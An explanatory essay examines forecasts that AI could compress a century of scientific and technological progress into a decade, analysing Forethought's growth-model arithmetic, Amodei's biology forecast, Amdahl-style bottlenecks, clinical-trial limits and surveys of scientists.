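# A century of progress in a decade: benchmarks for AI-driven acceleration and the effect of feedback loops

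## What the benchmarks measure

Artificial intelligence could speed up research and so bring new technology sooner. Forecasters usually describe the size of this effect by comparing it with the past, as in "a century of progress in a decade" or "twice the earlier rate of AI progress". The first phrase sums up the central claim of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper that William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research group Forethought. They ask readers to imagine everything that science and technology would deliver by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the rate of the last hundred years, and then to imagine it arriving within ten years. They think such a decade is more likely than not once AI can match human researchers. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has made a similar forecast for biology.

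A benchmark of this kind has a definite meaning only if it specifies what advances, the unit of progress, the baseline rate, the starting point, and the length of the window. Forethought's benchmark covers technology as a whole and measures progress in years at the pace of the past century. Its ten-year window starts when the research effort of all AI systems matches that of all human researchers. Because this could happen in 2030 or in 2045, the forecast has no calendar date on which it could fail.

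Research effort here means the thinking that goes into research, measured in equivalent human researchers. If AI systems contributed as much to science as 100,000 people working remotely, their research effort would be 100,000 researchers. Ten times the effort produces less than ten times the progress, because researchers duplicate one another's work and make the easier discoveries first.

A century of progress in a decade means an average speed-up of ten times, but the benchmark doesn't specify a peak. Ten years at ten times the old pace would meet it, and so would nine years at the old pace followed by one at 91 times that pace. If the pace began at its old level and rose by 47% every year, the decade would also add up to a century of progress, and its last year would run at about 33 times the old pace. Forethought illustrates a steady tenfold speed-up by compressing the years from 1925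 to 2025 into a decade, in which the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. At 33 times the old pace, it would last less than ten hours.

### Origins of the idea

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for AI-driven acceleration. He considered a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did. His argument also doesn't specify how much better each machine is than the last or how long its successor takes to build, so the explosion might take a week or a hundred years.

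In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) later put numbers on the acceleration, predicting that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the pace of the time. The figure assumes that the pace doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at the pace it reaches by its end, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and so on up to 10,240 in the tenth, for a total of 20,460. The same count yields Kurzweil's other claim, a century of progress in 25 calendar years (20 plus 40, plus half of the third decade's 80). This method is generous because it applies each decade's final pace to the whole decade. If the pace rises smoothly instead, the century contains a little under 15,000 years of progress, and the first 100 take about 30 calendar years.

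The doubling itself is the weaker part. Kurzweil supports it with his reading of how quickly historical milestones have followed one another, and with the speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers. But computing is only one technology, and it has improved exceptionally fast. Davidson (2021) points out in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a fairly constant rate since 1900. If the pace of technological progress had doubled every ten years, it should have had some visible effect on that rate.

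"A century in a decade" can mean matching the progress of the past century or making a hundred years of progress at the current pace. The two are equal only if the pace has been steady. In his essay, Kurzweil estimated that the whole twentieth century amounted to only about 25 years of progress at the pace of 2001. On that estimate, matching the twentieth century in a decade would take two and a half times the 2001 pace, while making a hundred years of progress at the 2001 pace would take ten times.

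Kurzweil's trend covers the whole history of technology and does not depend on one invention. *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (Karnofsky, 2021) focuses on AI systems that can do everything humans now do to advance science and technology. Existing computers help with research, but people still have to do part of the work, and the number of people grows slowly. Systems that could do all of it could also be copied at will, and the copies could work on making more and better copies. Karnofsky expected this to produce explosive progress but gave no figure. A system could meet his definition and still speed up progress only modestly.

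### Technology and the economy

Forecasters apply speed-up benchmarks to technology as a whole, economic growth, and the capabilities of AI. They express all three as multiples of an earlier pace, which makes them easy to confuse.

Technology as a whole is hard to measure because its advances have no common unit. Forethought's list of what the last century produced, for example, ranges from quantum theory and penicillin to game theory and animal rights. Economists usually use total factor productivity (TFP) instead, which is economic output per unit of combined labour and capital. A bakery that sells 5% more bread with the same staff and ovens has raised its TFP by 5%. If TFP grows by 1% a year, it rises about 2.7-fold over a century. To rise that much in a decade, it would have to grow by about 10.5% a year. TFP is convenient, but it captures an invention only once firms use it, and it may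 never capture a new proof or a better theory of justice.

Economic growth is easier to measure. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson defines explosive growth as gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, growing by 30% a year. That is ten times the average rate since 1900, and Davidson equates ten years of it with the technological and economic progress of the past hundred. The match is approximate because growth compounds. Ten years at 30% multiplies output by about 14, while a hundred years at 3% multiplies it by about 19.

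This benchmark covers the spread of inventions as well as their discovery. Britain and the United States took about 70 years, from around 1880 to 1950, to electrify their factories and homes. At ten times the pace, this would have taken seven years. But laboratories might well produce new technology ten times faster while firms and households adopt it at their usual speed. The technology benchmark would then be much closer to being met than the growth benchmark.

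World output can also grow without new technology, for example when population grows or poorer countries adopt machinery that richer ones already have. According to Davidson, this catch-up raised world growth between 1900 and 1960. Forethought therefore distinguishes a technology explosion from an industrial explosion, in which robots build factories that build more robots. An industrial explosion could multiply output for years using existing designs.

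### Progress in AI itself

The remaining benchmarks concern only AI. AI companies have set thresholds of this type, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Applying them requires a measure of how fast AI improves.

One approach is to measure what goes into a model. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 for leading language models, according to *Trends in AI* by the research group Epoch AI (last updated November 2026). Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less training compute to reach a given level of capability. If training a model takes 30,000 chips running for a month this year, and training an equally good one takes 10,000 of the same chips for a month next year, efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. With five times the compute and three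 times the efficiency, a developer can train as though it had fifteen times the compute and last year's methods.

Because these gains multiply, doubling the pace squares the yearly factor rather than doubling it. If efficiency normally triples each year, doubling the pace fits two years' gain into one, so efficiency grows ninefold in a year.

Estimates of how fast efficiency has been growing vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a review from February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three to four times a year. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* finds only about 1.6 times with data and model size held fixed. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 times for 2023 to 2025, because it includes gains from the later stages of training and follows the models that reached a given capability with the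 least compute so far. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives estimates between four and eight times for two generations of Llama models, one of which has a 95% interval from 1 (no gain) to 10. Doubling the rate squares the annual multiple, so "twice the earlier rate" could mean about 2.6 times a year or 3,600 times a year, depending on the baseline.

Some of this spread comes from measurement error, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a more fundamental reason. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of recent years to see how much compute each one saves. Most saved little, with the large exception of the move from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers, the type behind current language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times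 as much compute as the Transformer to reach a lenient standard of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. So when developers use more compute, measured efficiency rises relative to the LSTM even without new inventions, but stays flat relative to the Transformer. The experiments used models of at most 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far smaller than commercial ones, and the historical totals rest on a long extrapolation. Still, a rate of algorithmic progress is hard to interpret unless the reference algorithm and the scale are given.

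The other approach measures output. Most tests become too easy for leading models within one to three years, so Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, a model's expected score on a test is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A statistical procedure finds the values that best fit all the scores together. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but scores rise more steeply on ARC-AGI. A model that climbs from 140 to 150 on the index should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

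Epoch AI reports that the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in writing before they answer) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If the baseline is 6 points a year, AI progress has already more than doubled its pace, but if the baseline is 14, a doubling would require 28 points a year. Neither comparison shows whether AI's help with research caused the change.

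Fourteen points may also not represent more than twice as much progress as 6. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI has units of a constant size, as the Celsius scale does. The spacing of ECI points depends on the assumed curve and on the tests. Researchers design the tests to tell current models apart, so a change in test design can look like a change in the models. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, so steady progress on the index is exponential progress in task length. The objection leaves rankings mostly intact, and the essay concedes that another plausible curve would hardly alter the broad picture. Test design is a more serious problem because it makes the acceleration of 2024 less certain, although the distortion would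 have to be large to turn 6 points into 14 by itself.

### AI that improves AI

Unlike a battery, an AI system can help to make its successor. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this recursive self-improvement and uses the term broadly, from cases where humans still do almost all the work to full automation. In a modest example from 2022, researchers used AI to find a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI models.

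The software feedback loop is a narrower idea, in which AI improves AI software and the better AI then improves it further, without extra chips. The loop can also die out. In Forethought's example, the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, the second improves performance by only 1.5 times, and progress soon slows. For rapid progress to last, each doubling of research effort has to at least double the software's performance, many times over. Ord adds that much recent work models the loop as a gain in efficiency, with the same chips running ever more copies of an equally able researcher. Good, by contrast, had in mind machines that become more intelligent.

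Even a strong feedback loop would speed up AI first and other technology only later. Forethought expects the largest gains where researchers can work by reasoning or simulation, as in mathematics and computational biology, and smaller ones where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development and particle physics. It argues that fast fields can make up for slow ones because the benchmark is an average, and that abundant AI labour would get far more out of each experiment. But whether fast fields can make up for slow ones depends on how the average weights each field. If progress means longer lives and cheaper energy, advances in mathematics will not make up for stalled clinical trials, however many there are.

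Higher test scores also do not translate directly into research effort. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* records that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra led the ECI with 166 points but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering. Two months later, in a report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong tried six newer and older models on actual tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

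## Expert judgement: a century of biology in five to ten years

The most detailed forecast of this kind for a single field is about biology. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Amodei has worked in biology and neuroscience, but he also sells AI systems. He describes the forecast as a guess that could easily be wrong.

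Fifty years of progress in ten would be a fivefold speed-up, and a hundred years in five would be a twentyfold one, but Amodei argues for a speed-up of at least tenfold. His baseline is what biologists would achieve over the coming century without AI, while Forethought's extends the average pace of the last century. If unaided research slows because ideas get harder to find, Amodei's benchmark is easier to meet.

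Amodei counts the five to ten years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defines as a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do anything a person can do through a computer, and works on its own for days or weeks at a time. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment or tell people which experiments to run. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

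In 2024 Dario Amodei thought that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026, and his later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses the same definition of it. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, which meets part of that definition. Long unsupervised work looks further off, judging by Kelly Hong's tests of leading models on Epoch AI's own tasks. Powerful AI has therefore probably not arrived yet. If so, the five to ten years in his forecast have not begun, and the forecast cannot be proved wrong before the end of 2036.

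### Why ten times

Amodei borrows his method from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little once it has run out of planes. Amodei similarly asks how much a field would gain from extra intelligence before something else held it back.

His answer for biology depends on his estimate that biologists make about one major discovery a year and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things, such as genome sequencing, CRISPR (a method for editing genes), mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprogrammes immune cells to attack cancer. A few are ideas, such as the germ theory of disease.

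He thinks that more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A tiny number of people make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that they depend more on skill than on random search. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise it could edit genes. Successful projects often started small and with little support, so money was not the main constraint. And many of the discoveries do not depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time.

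This evidence has other possible interpretations. CRISPR may have taken 25 years because nobody had the right idea, or because the idea had to wait for other tools. Scientists who make one great discovery get better laboratories and more funding, which helps them make the next. A list of successes also leaves out the small, unfashionable projects that failed.

Even if the major discoveries came ten times as fast, biology as a whole might not speed up that much. If they account for half of progress and the other half continued at its old pace, overall progress would be only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei responds that almost everything else in biology and medicine follows from the major discoveries. This includes turning them into treatments, the point his critics dispute most.

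Amodei lists some outcomes that a century of biology might include: preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease, curing most mental illness, and doubling the human lifespan to about 150 years. He admits that he did not use a rigorous method to make the list, but some of the items extend past trends, and those can be checked.

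Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year. At that rate, they would fall by another 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred. Amodei thinks a cut of 95% or more is possible, which would take nearly 150 years at the old rate, so this item would require more than a century of ordinary progress. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 during the twentieth century, and a second doubling would continue the trend. But as he concedes, the earlier rise came mostly from preventing early deaths, especially in childhood, and slowing ageing is a different problem. He also points out that even if biologists made a doubled lifespan possible, nobody might be able to confirm it within the window. Confirmation could take decades.

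### Limits and delays

Amodei rejects the idea that powerful AI would transform the world within days, and also the idea that it would add very little. He names five factors that limit what intelligence can do:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells grow and animals age at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
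- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, small errors grow so quickly that even a vastly better forecaster sees only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** These include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

Apart from the physical laws, most of these limits become less restrictive over time. Researchers could use AI to develop cell cultures that replace animal tests, or to build a bigger particle accelerator that supplies the missing data. Amodei therefore expects powerful AI to run into obstacles at first and to find more ways around them later.

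Amodei is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but he is very sceptical of 100 years in one. Both 1,000 years in ten and 100 in one are average speed-ups of 100 times, but a single year leaves less time for unavoidable delays. Experiments take a minimum time, and scientists have to repeat them a minimum number of times to learn what they cannot deduce. Extra researchers can run more experiments in parallel, but they cannot eliminate these delays.

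Suppose every project takes four years, and AI lets scientists start ten times as many, each as valuable as before. For the first four years, results arrive at the old pace, from projects already under way. For the next six, they arrive at ten times that pace. The decade yields 64 years of progress (4 plus 60), and a century of progress would take 16 times the original number of projects. If every project takes only one year, 1,000 years of progress in a decade would take about 111 times the original number, which is conceivable with millions of AI researchers. But no number of projects could deliver a century of progress in the first year, because none of the new ones would have finished.

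Amodei offers ten times as a minimum for the rate of major discoveries and thinks that ten times more than that is possible over a decade, so by his own account the benchmark is fairly cautious. It also takes the feedback loop into account. In a footnote, he writes that powerful AI will probably help to create even more powerful AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine, because the extra intelligence runs into the same limits. If he is right, a strong loop could produce much smarter AI without speeding up medicine much beyond what its experiments allow.

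### Steps that cannot be hurried

Amdahl's law, from computer science, quantifies such limits. If a fraction f of a project's time cannot be shortened and the rest of the work runs s times faster, the project takes f + (1 − f)/s of its former time. Its speed-up is therefore 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s), which never exceeds 1/f, however large s becomes.

| Share that cannot be hurried | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Everything else instant |
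|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 40% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times | 2.5 times |

A tenfold speed-up requires a fixed share below 10%, or at most about 9% if everything else runs 100 times faster. If everything else runs only ten times faster, the fixed share must be zero. The formula assumes that a project's steps stay the same, whereas economists' growth models often allow abundant thinking to partly replace slow experiments.

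AI already makes some research steps far more than ten times faster. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that took only hours to read the literature, form hypotheses and interpret data, work that would typically take a research team weeks or months. But if these steps take up two months of a two-year project, doing them instantly makes the whole project only 1.09 times faster.

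Drug development has much longer waits. According to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approval for AI-Designed Drugs Probably Isn’t That Far Away* (2026), all the stages of a drug's clinical trials together take about a decade on average. A tenfold speed-up would leave about one year to recruit patients, treat them and wait for the results.

Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones, shows how hard this would be. The final trials of osteoporosis drugs typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years because researchers have to wait until enough of them have broken a bone, according to the geneticist Ruxandra Teslo in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. If the trials take ten years in all and nobody can shorten this wait, f is between 30% and 50%, and the speed-up is at most 2 to 3.3 times. Adding, say, five years of laboratory work before the trials raises the limit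 to between three and five times.

By contrast, regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, about 13 times faster than the average of a decade. Amodei cites them to support his main reply on clinical trials, that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit.

The statistics partly support his argument. Imagine a disease in which one untreated patient in 50 breaks a bone each year, and a one-year trial with 1,000 patients in each group. If the drug prevents every fracture, there will be about 20 fractures in the untreated group and none in the treated group, which is conclusive. If it prevents a quarter of them, there will be about 20 and 15, a difference that could easily be chance. Demonstrating that smaller benefit by the usual standards takes about 380 fractures, or about 7,000 patients followed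 for three years. Drugs that are much more effective could therefore have much shorter trials, but a one-year trial cannot detect harm that appears in the third year or show that the benefit lasts.

### Trials, institutions and adoption

In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei speculated that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with the time it takes. Her example is again osteoporosis, where animal tests predict unusually well which drugs will work, and about 84% of final trials succeed, compared with 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because a final trial costs between $500 million and $1 billion. The example shows that a drug with good odds can still need a long trial, but not that a dramatically effective drug would need one.

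A higher success rate could also bring a tenfold gain without faster trials. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If nearly all succeeded, the same number of trials would produce almost ten times as many new medicines, although the first of these would still take as long to arrive as new medicines do now.

Teslo doubts that AI can predict success so well without far more data from human patients, because results in cells and animals predict human results imperfectly. Those data come from trials, so slow trials also hold back the AI models. She expects regulatory reform to help more than better algorithms. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, and industry leaders told her that patients there receive their first doses about twice as soon as in the United States.

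Trials of AI-discovered drugs provide some early evidence. ProMarket describes a Boston Consulting Group analysis of about two dozen such molecules, in which 80 to 90% succeeded in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, compared with a historical norm of about half. In Phase 2, the first real test of whether a drug works, the success rate was about 40%, the same as for other drugs. If nothing else changes, an AI-discovered drug entering trials would be 1.6 to 1.8 times as likely as other drugs to reach the market.

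IQVIA (2026), a health data company, reports a Phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at emerging drug companies. It also found that development times across the industry had risen to match the longest of the past decade. US regulators had not fully approved any AI-designed drug as of October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026). Amodei's forecast assumes more powerful AI than the systems that produced these molecules, so they are a poor test of it. But his argument about trials depends on drugs being much more effective, and so far the improvement is mainly in safety.

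A wider objection is that adoption may be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that inventing AI methods, developing applications and adopting them each have their own timescale. In fields where errors are dangerous, they expect adoption to trail technical capability by decades, because institutions and regulators limit its speed. This could slow progress in medicine twice, since laboratories and regulators would first have to let AI direct research, and doctors would then have to use the results.

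Amodei has a good answer on the doctors. He argues that drugs are slow to develop but that doctors generally use them once they exist, whereas regulation and misplaced fears have held back other technologies that worked, such as nuclear power. His answer on the laboratories is less complete. He imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments and has robots or people carry them out, so scientists would not have to learn a new tool for every task. But laboratory owners would still have to give the AI that much control, and most work under rules that assume a human is in charge.

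### What scientists report so far

Surveys of scientists show that today's AI falls far short of a tenfold speed-up. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average. For someone with a 40-hour week, this means doing 40 hours of work in 33, a speed-up of about 1.2 times. The scientists put most of the saved time back into research. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it checking what the AI produced, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

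The survey also fits the argument about slow steps. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Automated laboratories might help, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they can handle only a few kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

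Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer research questions. If this lasts, it counts against Amodei's forecast, because he credits many major discoveries to projects that looked unpromising at first. However, the scientists came from online panels, so the sample may contain too many frequent AI users.

Amodei's own company, Anthropic, has published an estimate for biology well below ten times. Its economics team analysed about 207,000 research sessions for *How scientists use Claude* (2026) and modelled how much AI could raise scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), the model predicts that if AI took over every non-physical step of research and budgets stayed the same, output would rise 15 to 16 times in fields such as computing and mathematics. It would rise three to four times in biology and chemistry, where physical work takes about 40% of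 researchers' time. With current AI and wide adoption, the predicted gain is about two times in computing and 1.4 times in chemistry.

These estimates assume no automated laboratories and do not fully account for the quality of hypotheses. Amodei's case depends on better hypotheses. Turning a threefold or fourfold gain into a tenfold one would require each experiment to advance biology about three times as much as it does now. Scientists rarely ask AI for help with hypotheses yet. Generating ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. But the scientists Anthropic interviewed considered it the most important activity for new discoveries.

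OpenAI surveyed scientists in its own research programme about the future. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. Respondents were also asked to imagine an important discovery that would take ten years without AI. Of the 250 who answered, 72% thought AI would bring it forward by at least three years, but only 21.6% thought it would do so by seven to ten years, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026).

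Three years sooner is a speed-up of 1.4 times, and seven years sooner is 3.3 times. A tenfold speed-up would bring the discovery forward by nine years, so at most about a fifth of the respondents expected as large a speed-up as Amodei does. They had all applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, which probably makes them more optimistic than most scientists. But many of them may have been picturing a better version of the chatbot they already use, rather than millions of AI systems as capable as Nobel laureates working without rest.

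## Growth models: how much research a century in a decade needs

Amodei's forecast for biology rests on his judgement of what would hold research back. Forethought takes a more mechanical route to its century in a decade. Using a standard equation from growth economics, it works out how much research effort a century of progress would take, and then asks whether AI could supply that much within ten years. The equation is:

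growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, for which Forethought uses TFP, and S is research effort. The constant α only sets the scale. Lambda (λ) captures how much adding researchers in parallel speeds up progress. If λ were 1, ten times as many researchers would make progress ten times as fast. At Forethought's value of 0.75, ten times as many are only 5.6 times as fast, and a hundred times as many are 32 times as fast. Beta (β) captures how fast ideas get harder to find. At Forethought's value of 2.4, once technology has doubled, the same researchers raise it only about a fifth as fast. Keeping up the old pace would take about nine times as many researchers.

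Both values are based on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The paper estimates that the effective number of researchers rose about twentyfold between 1930 and 2020, while technology advanced at a roughly constant pace. These data determine the returns ratio, lambda divided by beta, more precisely than they determine either parameter alone. Beta is 3.1 if lambda is 1, and 2.4 if lambda is 0.75, the value Bloom and colleagues assume. The ratio is a little over 0.3 in both cases.

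When research effort grows at a steady rate, technology eventually grows at that rate times the returns ratio. Forethought assumes that without AI, effort would keep growing by 4% a year, close to its average since 1930. TFP would then grow by 1.25% a year and reach about 3.5 times its starting level after a hundred years. So a century of progress in a decade means raising TFP about 3.5-fold in ten years.

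### How much effort it takes

To make progress ten times as fast overnight, S^0.75 has to rise tenfold, which takes 21.5 times the research effort. Ideas would then also get harder to find ten times as fast, so effort would have to grow by 40% a year instead of 4% to hold the new pace. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold over the decade. Forethought also calculated numerically that, without the initial jump, effort would have to roughly double every year.

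An exact solution of the equation provides a check. The trick is to follow A^β instead of A. Its rate of change is β × α × S^λ, because the term for harder ideas cancels out. A decade's progress therefore depends only on the total of S^λ over the ten years. If A and S both start at 1, then:

A^2.4 = 1 + 0.03 × (total of S^0.75 over the period)

The 0.03 is beta times the baseline growth rate of 1.25%. Raising TFP 3.5-fold makes A^2.4 about 20, so the total has to reach 636. It does so after a hundred years of 4% growth in effort. Reaching 636 in ten years with a workforce of constant size would take about 254 times today's research effort from the first day.

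The next table applies this solution to three growth rates. The figures are a separate calculation, not Forethought's own.

| Yearly growth in research effort | Rise over the decade | Progress if effort starts at the human level | Progress if it starts at twice that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 1,000-fold | 81 years | 97 years |
| Fivefold (conservative scenario) | 10 million-fold | 279 years | 297 years |
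| 25-fold (aggressive scenario) | 100 trillion-fold | 658 years | 676 years |

There are two starting points because total research effort is twice the human effort when AI catches up with people. If only the AI half grows after that, the result is close to the lower figure. One doubling a year therefore falls slightly short of a century of progress, which requires between 2.0-fold and 2.2-fold growth a year.

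For fivefold growth, Forethought reports a 50-fold rise in TFP and more than 300 years of progress. The exact solution gives a 33-fold to 41-fold rise and slightly less than 300 years, but the difference doesn't affect the argument. Progress starts slowly, with only about 8 to 12 years' worth in the first two years, and reaches a century's worth after five to five and a half years.

Beta has no effect on the years in the table. If ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, both the AI decade and the ordinary century slow down, and the two effects cancel. Lambda matters, but not enough to overturn the result. With effort starting at the human level, the conservative scenario yields about 218 years if lambda is 0.5 and 310 if it is 1.

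Forethought cites some evidence that lambda is above 0.5, and an argument that it could be close to 1 for AI. A growing profession has to recruit less able people, which may explain part of the apparent waste among human researchers. Copies of an AI system would all be equally able, so they would avoid this source of waste.

### Where the effort would come from

Forethought bases its estimate of the supply on trends as of early 2025. Training compute was growing 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing more than tenfold. Running a model of a given ability was also getting about ten times cheaper each year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (words or parts of words) in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The stock of chips available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. At these rates, the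 number of AI researchers that could be run would grow about 25-fold a year.

At that rate, 100,000 AI researchers would grow to outnumber the world's roughly ten million human ones within a year and a half. Forethought thinks 25-fold is probably too low, because it counts only copies of equally able researchers, and developers could use the same gains to build more capable ones. The estimate also leaves out improvements made after a model's main training, which Anthropic informally put at a further threefold a year.

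In the conservative scenario, AI reaches the human level just as power shortages stop training runs from growing, and there is no software feedback loop. Algorithmic efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year and the supply of chips for running models doubles, so research effort grows fivefold a year. In the aggressive scenario, a feedback loop helps keep research effort growing at today's 25-fold yearly pace for ten more years.

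Newer figures weaken this conclusion only slightly. Training compute is growing fivefold a year. Even if algorithmic efficiency improves only 1.6-fold a year, the lowest recent estimate, research effort would still grow about 20-fold a year by Forethought's method.

A more serious doubt concerns how far better training lowers the cost of running models. In its main text, Forethought assumes that doubling effective compute halves the running cost. But in a footnote, it uses research on language models to derive a different rule, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective compute. Under that rule, tenfold growth in effective compute makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and research effort grows eightfold instead of 25-fold. The fall in prices supports the main text's rule, but prices also reflect cheaper chips and competition between sellers.

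The conservative scenario also awkwardly assumes that a power shortage stops training runs from growing while the chips for running models multiply a thousandfold. Forethought itself cites evidence that developers do best to divide their computing about evenly between training and running models, so a shortage that stopped growth in one would probably slow growth in the other.

If the number of chips stopped growing, the remaining 2.5-fold gain in efficiency would still bring 125 to 142 years of progress in the decade. Under the footnote's stricter rule, it would bring only 43 to 56 years. So the conservative scenario has a large margin, but one that could disappear if two of its assumptions were both wrong.

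### When AI matches human researchers

All of this starts when AI matches the research effort of all human researchers. In March 2025, Forethought wrote that this was likely "within the coming years", but it has since revised the web version to "within the coming decade or two".

The evidence in both versions is now old. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, leading models' scores rose from barely better than guessing to above the experts' in 18 months. The models also matched specialists on machine-learning problems with a time limit of about four hours, and the length of such tasks they could complete was doubling roughly every seven months. Forethought warned that these tests were tidier than real research, where people have to choose a direction, work with other teams and wait days for a result.

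That warning still holds. AI systems have since proved famous mathematical conjectures, which is harder than anything on Forethought's list, but leading models still fell short in Kelly Hong's tests on real work. Progress since early 2025 makes an early date more likely, but it hasn't shown that AI can do a researcher's whole job.

### What the model counts as progress

Economists infer TFP from the growth that remains after they have accounted for labour and capital, so the estimate depends on their accounting choices. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) list several of these choices in *Estimating Idea Production*, including how much growth to credit to better education and whether to separate new ideas from better use of existing resources. Moving workers out of badly run firms, for example, can raise an economy's TFP without any new ideas.

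Research effort is no easier to measure. Bloom and colleagues left lighting out of their study because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all helped to make it cheaper, and they could not work out whose research to count. Erdil and colleagues also report that often no available measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than a model that ignores research effort.

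This probably reflects the data more than how research works. Forethought notes that few people would deny that more researchers produce more research, all else being equal. Even so, the equation is a reasonable assumption rather than a well-tested law, and Forethought applies it to increases in effort hundreds of thousands of times larger than any in the historical record.

The baseline is also generous because it assumes that research effort grows by 4% a year for a century, which would mean about 500 million researchers, up from ten million today. Forethought acknowledges that population growth, now around 1% a year and falling, eventually limits the number of researchers. If effort grew by only 1% a year, TFP growth would gradually fall to about 0.3%.

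Even 4% annual growth in research effort might be too slow to sustain the past pace of progress. According to *Is Our Research Productivity In Decline?* (2022), Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that effort must double every 13 years to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but at 4% growth it doubles only every 18 years. Without AI, the next hundred years would therefore probably bring less progress than a century at the past pace.

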